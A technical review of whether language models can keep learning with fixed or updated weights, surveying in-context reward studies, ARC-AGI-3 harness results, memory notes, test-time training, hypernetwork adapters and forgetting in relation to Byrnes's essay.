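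None of the three main controlled studies makes this comparison. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model. One row of its results is labelled "Base", but this refers to models without any added method, not to models trained only on text. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and instruction-following versions of Qwen and Llama. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls Qwen3 its base model but uses it in thinking mode, so the model had apparently already been post-trained.

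Success in these studies is therefore not evidence that imitation alone can teach a model to keep learning with its weights fixed. It could still be evidence against Byrnes's broader belief that no kind of training can do this, if what the model learns is rich enough to meet his definition. Failure is relevant to both claims because post-trained models have also trained on text, although post-training might have weakened an ability that the base model had.

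### Earlier attempts and their scores as input

Song and colleagues used a very simple procedure. The model attempts a task and receives a number as its reward. On the next attempt, its input contains the task, all the earlier attempts and their rewards. If $q$ is the task, $\tau_i$ an attempt and $r_i$ its reward, the model produces attempt $t$ according to

$$\tau_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q, C_t), \qquad C_t = \big((\tau_1, r_1), \dots, (\tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\big)$$

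The weights $\theta$ stay the same, so any improvement beyond luck must come from the growing record $C_t$. The input also includes an instruction, which in the most successful version alternates between a request for an answer unlike any earlier one and a request for the model's best answer, based on the attempts with the highest rewards.

One task was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be combined as (1 + 2 + 3) × 4. GPT-4.1 worked through each attempt in four steps. The same model, with a different prompt, then scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24.

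After 50 attempts, the model had solved 90 per cent of 100 problems at least once, compared with 49 per cent when it made independent attempts, without seeing the earlier ones. Two methods that use written feedback did no better than independent attempts. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own answers, reached 47 per cent, and Reflexion, in which it writes a reflection after each attempt, reached 44 per cent.

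A problem counts as solved here if any attempt so far has succeeded, so a model can raise its score just by trying more varied answers. Song and colleagues checked for this by asking only for new answers and leaving out the rewards, and performance was much worse. It also dropped when they set every reward to 0 or when they kept only the last three attempts in the input.

These controls leave some doubt about what the rewards contributed. Setting every reward to 0 gives the model false information, that every step was hopeless, rather than no information. The version without rewards also used a different instruction from the full method. The rewards came from GPT-4.1, so they could only give the model information it could already work out with another prompt.

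In another experiment, the model had to write the abstracts of scientific papers that had appeared after its training data ended, so it could not have known them already. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording it reproduced. Scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while scores for independent attempts and Reflexion levelled off early. The rewards must therefore have guided the model, but it was learning the wording of one hidden text from scores that showed how close each attempt came.

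The method's advantage over written feedback was smaller for a model that already reasoned at length. On problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, Qwen3-32B without its thinking mode solved 33 per cent with the method, 23 per cent with Reflexion and 9 per cent with neither. In thinking mode, it solved 60 per cent with either method and 52 per cent with neither. On problems from AIME, another mathematics competition, it solved 80 per cent in thinking mode with the method and 83 per cent with Self-Refine.

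Song and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within each layer, attended to an earlier answer differently depending on its reward. The relationship was statistically significant in 597 of 2,048 heads (29 per cent), far more than the 5 per cent expected by chance. The network therefore responds to the reward, but it might not use the reward to find better answers.

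### Wrong and missing rewards

Kwon and colleagues tested the role of the reward more directly by changing it while leaving everything else the same. They gave the model its earlier attempts with true rewards, random rewards, no rewards or flipped ones. To flip a reward, they replaced $r$ with

$$r' = r_{\max} - r + r_{\min}$$

A program that passes 90 per cent of its tests would receive a reward of 0.1 instead of 0.9. A model that learns from rewards should then copy its worst programs and avoid its best ones.

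The tasks came from two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and from ScienceWorld, a text game in which the player carries out simple science experiments. Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each programming task and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, and saw at most ten earlier attempts at a time. It did better when it saw earlier attempts with their true rewards than when it saw no record of them. The improvement was almost as large when the rewards were random or missing, and only slightly smaller on the programming tasks when they were flipped.

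In this experiment, the model's record could develop differently under each kind of reward, so Kwon and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the model always saw the same five attempts and only the rewards changed. They tested six models on 60 programming tasks, which gave 360 pairs of model and task. The record did not help in 213 pairs. In 133 pairs it helped, but random or flipped rewards worked at least as well as true ones. True rewards worked better than both in only 14 pairs.

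That count may understate how useful rewards can be. If rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would still have given the best result by chance in about a third of the 147 pairs where the record helped. They did so in fewer than a tenth, so ties were probably common. Rewards cannot make a difference on a task that the model solves equally well under every condition.

Kwon and colleagues also measured how strongly the model copies what it sees. They compared the probability of an attempt $\tau^*$ when the record $M$ includes it with its probability when the record leaves it out:

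$$\Delta = \log \pi_\theta(\tau^* \mid q, M) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau^* \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau^*\})$$

For the worst of ten attempts, shown without rewards, the difference was 0.416 per token, so the model was about 1.5 times as likely to produce each token of a bad program after seeing it. With the record, 34 per cent of its new programs matched one of the ten, compared with 16 per cent by chance without it. Telling the model not to repeat earlier failures had almost no effect.

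Rewards shifted this copying slightly in the right direction. Kwon and colleagues report that the largest effect of a reward on the log-probabilities was about 14 per cent of the effect of showing the worst attempt. For the best attempt, rewards had a larger effect relative to showing the attempt. Showing it raised the share of new programs that matched it from 1.1 to 1.8 per cent, and adding the true rewards raised the share to 3.0 per cent. Moving the same attempt to the end of the record raised the share to 13.2 per cent.

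The earlier attempts helped even when they were incorrect. On MBPP+, the model's average reward was 0.245 when it was given its own record of attempts, 0.243 when Kwon and colleagues shuffled the middle lines of each program, and 0.242 when they inserted a token that stopped the programs from running. It fell to 0.122 when the record came from a different task. Even a broken program may show the model what a solution should look like, and the model can fill in the rest from its knowledge of programming.

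Kwon and colleagues conclude that this is ordinary in-context learning, not reinforcement learning. They compare it to a 2022 finding by Sewon Min and colleagues that models given worked examples in their input do nearly as well with random answers in those examples as with correct ones.

Kwon and colleagues' evidence is strong for the tasks they used, but the model had little need for rewards in those tasks. A good programmer who sees ten programs can often tell which ones work without a label. When the task is to choose arms on an unfamiliar slot machine or guess a hidden abstract, only the reward shows how good an attempt was. This may explain much of the difference from Song and colleagues' results. The models also differed, since Kwon and colleagues tested none with more than 100 billion parameters and used a 9-billion-parameter model for most of their analysis.

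### Training a model to use its earlier attempts

Lin, Zhu and colleagues studied whether further training can make a language model better at learning while its weights are fixed. Their method, ORBIT, applies the idea behind RL² to a language model. The model plays the same game three times in a row with the full record of its play in its input, and its reward is the number of times it succeeds.

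The weight updates compare several runs of the same game. If $R_k$ is the number of successes in run $k$ of $K$, the run's advantage is

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

Suppose four runs end with 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes. The average is 1, so the advantages are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Training makes the choices in the last run more likely and those in the first run less likely.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues trained the model on five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits. They then froze its weights and tested it on two new games. In one, it had to find its way through a maze while seeing only its immediate surroundings. The other was Mastermind, in which it had to guess a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same five games but rewarded it for success in single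 attempts.

The table gives the share of successes on the third attempt for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Reward for single attempts | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Reward across three attempts | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In Mastermind, each attempt allowed only three guesses, so by the third attempt the model had feedback from six earlier guesses. The model trained on single attempts had learned to play games, but apparently not to use this feedback. A model that fails its first two attempts and then succeeds cannot be copying a good example, because its record contains no solution.

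In the maze, some of the benefit came from reinforcement learning in general rather than ORBIT specifically. After a failed first attempt, the original model visited an average of 1.64 new places on its second, compared with 4.11 for the model given ordinary reward training and 4.69 for the model trained with ORBIT.

Larger models gained more on the third attempt, and the 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much more capable commercial model, on these two games. For the size comparison, however, Lin, Zhu and colleagues reported the saved version of each model that did best on the third attempt, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

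Post-training can therefore teach a model to learn from experience in its input, and the skill can carry over to a new game. The confound matters because commercial models may have had similar training. But in these games a model only has to work out where the walls are or which sequence the game is using. The longest maze run lasts 27 moves, far too few to show whether a model with fixed weights can build up knowledge over a long time.

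### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of learning in use. It consists of turn-based games on a coloured grid. Players receive no instructions, so they have to work out what their actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, designed the games to require only basic concepts that people do not need to study. It tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

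People do not necessarily solve every game, and a player's score depends on the number of actions used as well as on success. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, leading models could barely play it. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reports a best score of 0.37 per cent, which ARC Prize later revised to 0.50 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent in September, or 99.9 per cent with a different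 harness.

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and selects what goes into the model's input. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for all companies. It lets the model write notes and carry them forward, but the model must select what to keep. The provider adapter, which produced the higher score, uses the developer's own tools for managing the input.

OpenAI had drawn attention to the harness in July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. After every action, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning behind it. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but had to interpret the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

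OpenAI changed both settings by using its own harness. The harness kept the reasoning in the input, and when the record grew too long, the model summarised it (a process called compaction) instead of losing the beginning. The same model then scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standardised approach to keep comparisons fair. Both sides have a point, because the two setups measure different things. The standard harness shows how well a model can learn when it has to choose what to remember, while OpenAI's version shows how well it learns with the memory that its users normally get.

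The gap was even larger for Astra, as ARC Prize's results show:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, as many reports did, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent.

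With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. In a statement that OpenAI published with the model, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this a meaningful step change "in how efficiently it learns". ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems. It now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

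These results are good evidence that a model can learn the rules of a new game with its weights fixed, because a model that could only repeat familiar strategies would not do so well in games that come without instructions. The large effect of the harness also supports this, since the weights were the same in both cases and only the information the model could keep changed.

These tests are weaker evidence about the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind. Unlike the deep Q-network, Astra starts with concepts such as walls, enemies and keys, and only has to find out which of them apply. ARC Prize left out anything that takes years of study, so the games do not test whether a model could acquire that kind of knowledge. The games also have fixed rules and clear endings. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence.

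The scores also do not show how much of the ability to learn a game this way comes from imitation and how much from post-training. OpenAI says that it trains its models to reason privately before they act and to keep that reasoning as a conversation goes on, so post-training may contribute a good deal to it.

### What notes and memory files store

A frozen model can keep what it has learned if other software saves it. The model writes a note, and the software stores the note in a file and later puts it back into the model's input. Programming assistants often use such files to remember how a project works. If the notes become too large for the input, the software can search them and add only those that seem relevant.

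When Astra plays ARC-AGI-3, it keeps notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it makes up as it plays. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each instruction is the colour of a movable part. A person would struggle to read this without seeing the game, but the model can follow it on the next turn. The provider adapter also preserves a record of the model's reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so outsiders do not know everything it stores.

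Notes can also be programs. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. The model built up knowledge in stages, and the programs could carry out calculations too long for a forward pass.

Access to such tools does not guarantee good results. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a version of the software agent OpenClaw that had memory and could run code scored only 5.2 per cent on the public games in May 2026. The DreamTeam system scored 38.1 per cent in the same month. Its six agents shared a set of files and revised a working model of each game as they played. The two systems may have used different language models, so the gap does not show how much the shared files helped.

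Summaries can also lose useful detail. In the Game of 24, Reflexion's written reflections were less effective than the full attempts with their rewards. But summaries can reduce repetition. Kwon and colleagues found that when the model saw a summary of what had gone wrong instead of the programs themselves, the share of new programs that matched the old ones fell from about 30 to 12 per cent.

The ARC-AGI-3 games also provide a small test of whether one model's notes can help another. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a system in which agents write manuals for the games they have played. Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4 per cent after receiving GPT-5.6's manuals. Byrnes and the commenter Alex disagree over whether text can pass on the results of long thought to a model with fixed weights. In this test, text apparently could, at least for rules that take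 a few hundred actions to discover.

However, Agno, the company behind the system, lists no result for Gemini without the manuals on its published scoreboard, so it is unclear how much they helped. Other models given GPT-5.6's manuals scored between 50 and 89 per cent, although some had not finished. GPT-5.6 scored 96.2 per cent when it started without manuals. It scored 94.8, 100 and 100 per cent in three later runs that started from earlier experience, and used 16 to 24 per cent fewer actions. Its knowledge of the games therefore lasted from one run to the next. But it had already played these games, and anyone can study the public set, so the runs do not show that it had become better at learning new ones.

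### New concepts

None of these tests resembles Byrnes's linear algebra experiment, in which a textbook would supply a subject missing from the training text. The test with hidden abstracts comes closest, because the model could not have learned them beforehand. But it could write them using words and scientific ideas it had already learned.

New mathematical proofs are a possible source of evidence, since nobody has demonstrated them before. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The conjecture is that if no single line is the only connection between two parts of a network, some collection of closed loops covers every line exactly twice. OpenAI mentions the result only in passing in its post on ARC-AGI-3 and does not explain there how anyone checked the proof.

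Even a correct proof would not settle whether Byrnes's prediction is right, because a model can prove something new by combining methods it learned in training, and its post-training may have included a lot of mathematics. Stronger evidence would be a series of results in which the model introduces a concept, uses it to develop others, and still relies on them months later with its weights unchanged.

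A more practical version of the linear algebra experiment would use a model trained only on text from before some discovery. Researchers could give the model modern textbooks on the subject and test it on problems that the books do not answer. They could then train a copy on the same books and compare the two. If the copy did much better, the textbooks contained what was needed, but the frozen model could not make full use of it. The researchers would also have to keep modern knowledge out of the post-training, since examples written by present-day people or models could reveal part of the answer.

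### Whether a longer input is enough

Researchers disagree about how far learning from the input can go. Song and colleagues see it as a way for models to keep improving without costly retraining. They follow David Silver and Richard Sutton in arguing that models must learn from experience they generate themselves. They also cite Sutton's hypothesis that all goals amount to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". Neither idea requires the weights to stay fixed, and Silver's and Sutton's best-known systems learn by changing them.

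Kwon and colleagues are more doubtful and question "whether context alone is enough to adapt to all tasks". They think a model that mostly imitates its input will struggle when a task requires behaviour it would not normally produce. Byrnes goes further and expects neither textbooks nor the model's own notes to be enough for a new field.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues describe learning from the input as a promising alternative to continual learning through weight updates, because the latter "remains an open problem". Their experiments stopped at three attempts per game, mainly because the complete record had to fit into an input of about 32,000 tokens. Longer inputs would allow more attempts, but the model would still have to work out what matters in a growing record with its weights fixed.

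## Systems that change a language model's weights while it is in use

Engineers can keep a learning algorithm running while a model is in use, instead of training a frozen network to imitate one. Test-time training does this by updating the model's weights on data from the task at hand. Ordinary training code outside the model makes the updates, as it does for a deep Q-network, so the model's number of layers does not limit how many updates can be made in sequence. But the system needs something useful to learn from, and the updates must not damage what the model has already learned.

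### One round of learning

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, studied language model agents that learn while they work through a series of related tasks, such as repairs to one software project. In one version, each round of learning goes as follows:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, each in a fresh copy of the environment.
2. A grader scores the attempts. For a repair, it runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if the repair passes and 0 if it fails.
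3. An update rule called GRPO compares the attempts as ORBIT does. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, and the update favours choices from attempts with a positive advantage.
4. The system applies the update to a small set of added weights, leaves the original weights alone, and starts the next round.

The added weights form a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

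$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 32, as in this study, $B$ and $A$ together have 262,144, or 1.6 per cent as many. Engineers can remove an adapter that does harm, but while it is attached it can affect everything the model does.

Grading is easy when a project has tests, but most requests to a language model have no such tests, and a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. A grader also has to score some attempts higher than others. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same grade, so every advantage is 0 and the weights do not change.

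### Practice problems, self-written lessons and instant adapters

When every attempt at a very hard problem fails, a system has no successes to learn from. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, gets around this by practising on variants of the problem. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. For the hardest problems, it generates millions of variants and runs reinforcement learning on them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, using several days of computation.

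Other systems described by Mirtaheri and colleagues train on texts similar to the input, on the worked examples that come with a task, or on the answer that most of the model's attempts produce. Most of these methods adapt the model to one task or a fixed set of tasks and then reset it, so they improve performance on the current problem but the gains don't accumulate across problems.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes down statements that follow from it, and a short training run on this text then changes the model's weights. Beforehand, reinforcement learning teaches the model to write useful statements by rewarding those that lead to better answers after the update. When tested on questions without seeing the passage, the model answered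 33.5 per cent correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0 per cent after training on its own statements as well.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, replaced the training run with a single forward pass. Their hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, reads a document and produces an adapter in less than a second. If $c$ is the document, $x$ a question and $y$ an answer, training adjusts the hypernetwork's weights $\phi$ to minimise

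$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\;\|\;p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they are equal. The first set comes from the original model with the document in its input, and the second from the same model with the adapter but without the document. Over many documents, the hypernetwork therefore learns to produce weight changes that have the same effect as having the document in the input.

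On SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions, the adapted model reached 82.5 per cent of the score the original model achieved with the passage in its input. In a simpler test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in a long text. Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork for this test on texts of at most 256 tokens, but the adapted model's recall remained nearly perfect on texts of up to 40,000 tokens, whereas the original model can take in only about 8,000.

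Doc-to-LoRA trains its hypernetwork to match a frozen model that has the document in its input. This limits what the method could do in Byrnes's linear algebra experiment, because if the frozen model cannot understand a textbook, the hypernetwork has only that model's confused answers to imitate. The method makes knowledge from the input last longer and require less computation to use, but its training objective does not reward any deeper understanding.

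Doc-to-LoRA splits a long text into chunks and joins their adapters, so the combined adapter grows with the text. When a model learns from many documents in sequence, storing a separate adapter for each one can become unsustainable, as Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Merger*. They instead merge the hypernetwork's intermediate results and turn them into one adapter of fixed size, which worked better than merging finished adapters. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights each time a supervisor comments on its work.

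### Learning in the input, in the weights, or in both

An agent that works in one place for a long time can keep its past attempts in its input, train on them, or do both. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared these options using Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, without its thinking mode. They used 109 tasks from four existing benchmarks:

- 22 repairs to xarray, a Python library
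- 21 jobs in a simulated set of apps, such as sorting photos into folders
- 22 measurements of temperatures and melting points in the text game ScienceWorld
- 44 corrections to faulty queries for a financial database

The agent attempted the tasks in each group one after another, in five different random orders. The score for each task came only from the first 16 attempts, before the agent had learned anything from that task. Any rise in scores therefore had to come from what the agent had learned on earlier tasks.

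The researchers tested two update rules, GRPO and SDPO. SDPO is a form of self-distillation in which the model trains to match the predictions it would make if it had also seen a successful attempt or the grader's comments. The researchers also tried four ways of choosing which attempts to keep in the input. The best was to keep one successful attempt per task and stop adding more once the space was full. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with every agent that kept a record using this method.

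| What changes | xarray | Apps | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights (SDPO) | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights (GRPO) | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Input | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Input and weights (SDPO) | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Input and weights (GRPO) | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

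Keeping a record of past attempts in the input added 20.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.2 for GRPO alone. Adding GRPO to the best kind of record gained another 2.2 points. This gain is small relative to the variation between task orders, and the researchers picked the best kind of record after seeing the results. But GRPO raised the mean with all four kinds. When the record also included failed attempts and stopped growing once full, GRPO raised the mean from 43.5 to 49.8 per cent and improved results in all 20 combinations of task group and order.

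The agent's behaviour suggests why the two kinds of learning might complement each other. With a record of earlier tasks, the agent spent less time rediscovering how the apps or the code worked, but it also became careless. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. With GRPO added, the agent checked less often at first, then returned to checking later in the run. This may be because GRPO discourages shortcuts that lead to wrong answers, although Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test whether the extra checks caused the higher scores.

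The runs were short, with GRPO taking eight optimiser steps per task and between 168 and 352 per run. Longer runs might favour weight updates, because the record eventually fills the model's input. On the xarray tasks, a record that included failures was full by the fifth task. Over the remaining tasks, the agent succeeded in 39.2 per cent of attempts with fixed weights and 43.5 per cent with GRPO, though some of this gain could have come from updates made before the record was full. On the database tasks, the longest series, GRPO alone did slightly better than the record alone, but this could be due to the kind of task rather than the length of the series.

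To find out where the agents stored what they had learned, the researchers retested some of them on the same tasks with either the adapter or the record removed. One xarray agent succeeded in 43.8 per cent of attempts with both its adapter and its record, 32.1 per cent with only the adapter, and 23.6 per cent with only the record. Some of what it had learned was therefore in its weights. However, it had seen these tasks before, so it may have partly memorised the solutions.

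However, Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fallah and others in which weight updates beat learning from the input on a task where the model had to follow adversarial instructions. The setting Mirtaheri and colleagues used is also easier than continuous work in the world. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes that a continual learner should get no signal when its task changes, should live a single life without resets, and should update throughout. The agents in the comparison updated as they went, but each task had a clear start and each attempt began in a fresh environment.

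### Why training on a model's own outputs can reduce forgetting

Weight updates bring back the problem of catastrophic interference, in which training on a new task damages performance on earlier ones. Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* reviews the usual remedies. Engineers can mix in examples from earlier training, penalise the model for departing from its previous answers, restrict which weights can change, or make smaller updates. Mixing in old examples is simple and works well for small networks, but it is harder for a language model because its original training data are vast and often not public.

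The training method also affects forgetting. Wolfe describes a study that trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, on seven sets of questions one after another, without repeating questions from earlier sets. After supervised training, its average accuracy across all seven was 54 per cent, and it had forgotten the earliest sets most. After reinforcement learning, it performed about as well as a model trained on all seven sets together.

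One explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it generates itself, so training mostly adjusts the probabilities of answers it already gives. Supervised training uses answers from a fixed dataset, including some the model would almost never give.

The KL divergence shows the difference because its value depends on the order of the two distributions. If $p$ is the target and $\pi$ the model, supervised training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the starting model minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, where $p$ is now a target that favours answers with high rewards.

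Suppose two answers are equally good, so the target gives each a probability of 50 per cent, but the model gives the first answer 99 per cent of the time. The two divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = 0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

Supervised training penalises the model heavily for neglecting the second answer, so the model has to change. Reinforcement learning gives a model that already has one good answer less reason to change, so it may alter the shared weights less.

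Training a model on its own outputs can still make it perform worse. In the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, SDPO also used the model's own attempts, but it lowered success on the app tasks from 57.7 to 44.8 per cent. Such training can reinforce a model's bad habits if the training signal favours them. They suspect that the teacher version of the model skips exploration because it sees a solution in advance, and that the student version learns to skip it too.

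### Learning when tasks and facts change

The agents in that comparison stayed in one environment, where old experience remained useful. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested what happens when the task or the facts change. They compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode:

- GEPA and ACE rewrite the model's instructions or a written playbook and leave its weights alone.
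- SFT is ordinary supervised training, and SDFT adds a pull towards the model's own earlier predictions.
- GRPO and SDPO train on answers that the model generates. SDPO here learns from pairs of better and worse answers, unlike the method of the same name in the other comparison.
- Cartridges compresses a body of text into a reusable KV cache, and In-place TTT makes temporary weight changes for each input.

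In three of the four experiments, each stage supplied about 500 training examples. The supervised and reinforcement methods took about 16 optimiser steps per stage.

The first of these experiments had three stages: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and answering questions about biology. GEPA improved by almost 40 per cent on finance during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects. This supports the idea that training a model on its own predictions can preserve its existing abilities. But SFT used a learning rate ten times smaller than SDFT's because it collapsed at the higher one, so the two methods differed in more than their training targets.

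Another experiment tested knowledge of facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, in three monthly stages, and of facts that had not. GEPA learned the most new facts, scoring 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts without a matching loss on unchanged facts.

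Much of this damage disappeared when Harrington and colleagues cleaned the data. Many of the supposed changes had been formatting edits, and the scoring had given no credit for partly correct answers. On the cleaned data, SFT and SDFT neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last set of new facts, up from 0.17 before training, and lost little or nothing on the old ones. The cleaned results are more reliable evidence about forgetting, though they come from a single random seed. They suggest that 48 updates in total produced modest learning at best.

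The third experiment used a much noisier signal. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse, probably because stock-market rewards often reinforce bad predictions that happened to come true. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 per cent, but by the end only one future year remained, with 50 test reports. On 50 reports, 62 per cent would be 31 correct predictions, and random guessing does at least that well about 6 per cent of the time.

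The researchers also gave agents chains of tasks in a simulated Gmail, where each step depended on the agent's earlier actions. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 0 to 40.0 per cent after supervised training on a stronger agent's successful runs. This training is behavioural cloning, so the result shows that the smaller model could acquire a skill from a teacher, but doesn't show that it could learn from its own experience.

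Harrington and colleagues conclude that different kinds of change need different methods. Their results are consistent with the other comparison, where past attempts helped a lot, because a record of old tasks helps most when the new tasks are similar. Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same limit when they moved an agent's record to another environment. Records from the other three environments improved performance on xarray but reduced it on the app tasks.

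### Updates from live use

At least one company already updates a commercial model's weights using data from live use. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning on data from real coding sessions, and updates it as often as every five hours.

Such updates can teach the model which kinds of edit work well across many users. This is different from working on one company's code for months and coming to understand it better than any newcomer could. Frequent updates also leave less time to test each version. A developer who releases a frozen model can examine it once, but if the weights change daily, the results of a safety test may not hold for the next day's version.

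### Whether such systems answer Byrnes

One commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed that a model could learn something from its input, train on the results, and repeat. Byrnes replied, in line with the essay, that any learning would come from the update code, not from imitation. On this view, AlphaProof and GRPO are not evidence against his thesis, because they learn through human-written update rules driven by rewards.

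Doc-to-LoRA fits this division less neatly. Another commenter cited it to dispute the broader claim that language models are inherently disadvantaged at continual learning, but accepted that it did not directly contradict the essay. Byrnes answered that it was not what he meant by real continual learning. That seems right, because the adapter can only pass on what a frozen model gets from a document. But the hypernetwork learned how to turn a document into weight changes by imitating a model with the document in its input. Imitation can therefore produce a way of updating weights, at least when the teacher has read something new rather than spent years becoming an expert.

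Byrnes also doubts that language models working in a closed loop would produce new concepts. If the models only train on one another's text, it is hard to see what would correct a shared misunderstanding. In AlphaProof, a proof checker rejects mistakes no matter how many models agree on them. AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go, and through self-play it found variations that professionals had not known. A loop with a reliable outside check can therefore find things that were not in its training data. However, neither example shows a language model inventing a body of concepts like linear algebra and building on it, and many subjects have no equivalent of a proof checker.

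The commenter Alex questioned whether AI systems would need to learn anything so deep to automate AI research. In training, models already learn the well-developed concepts of fields such as statistics and machine learning, and Alex thinks much of the remaining progress requires little beyond those concepts. Modest learning from recent experience could then have large practical effects, even if Byrnes is right about new fields.

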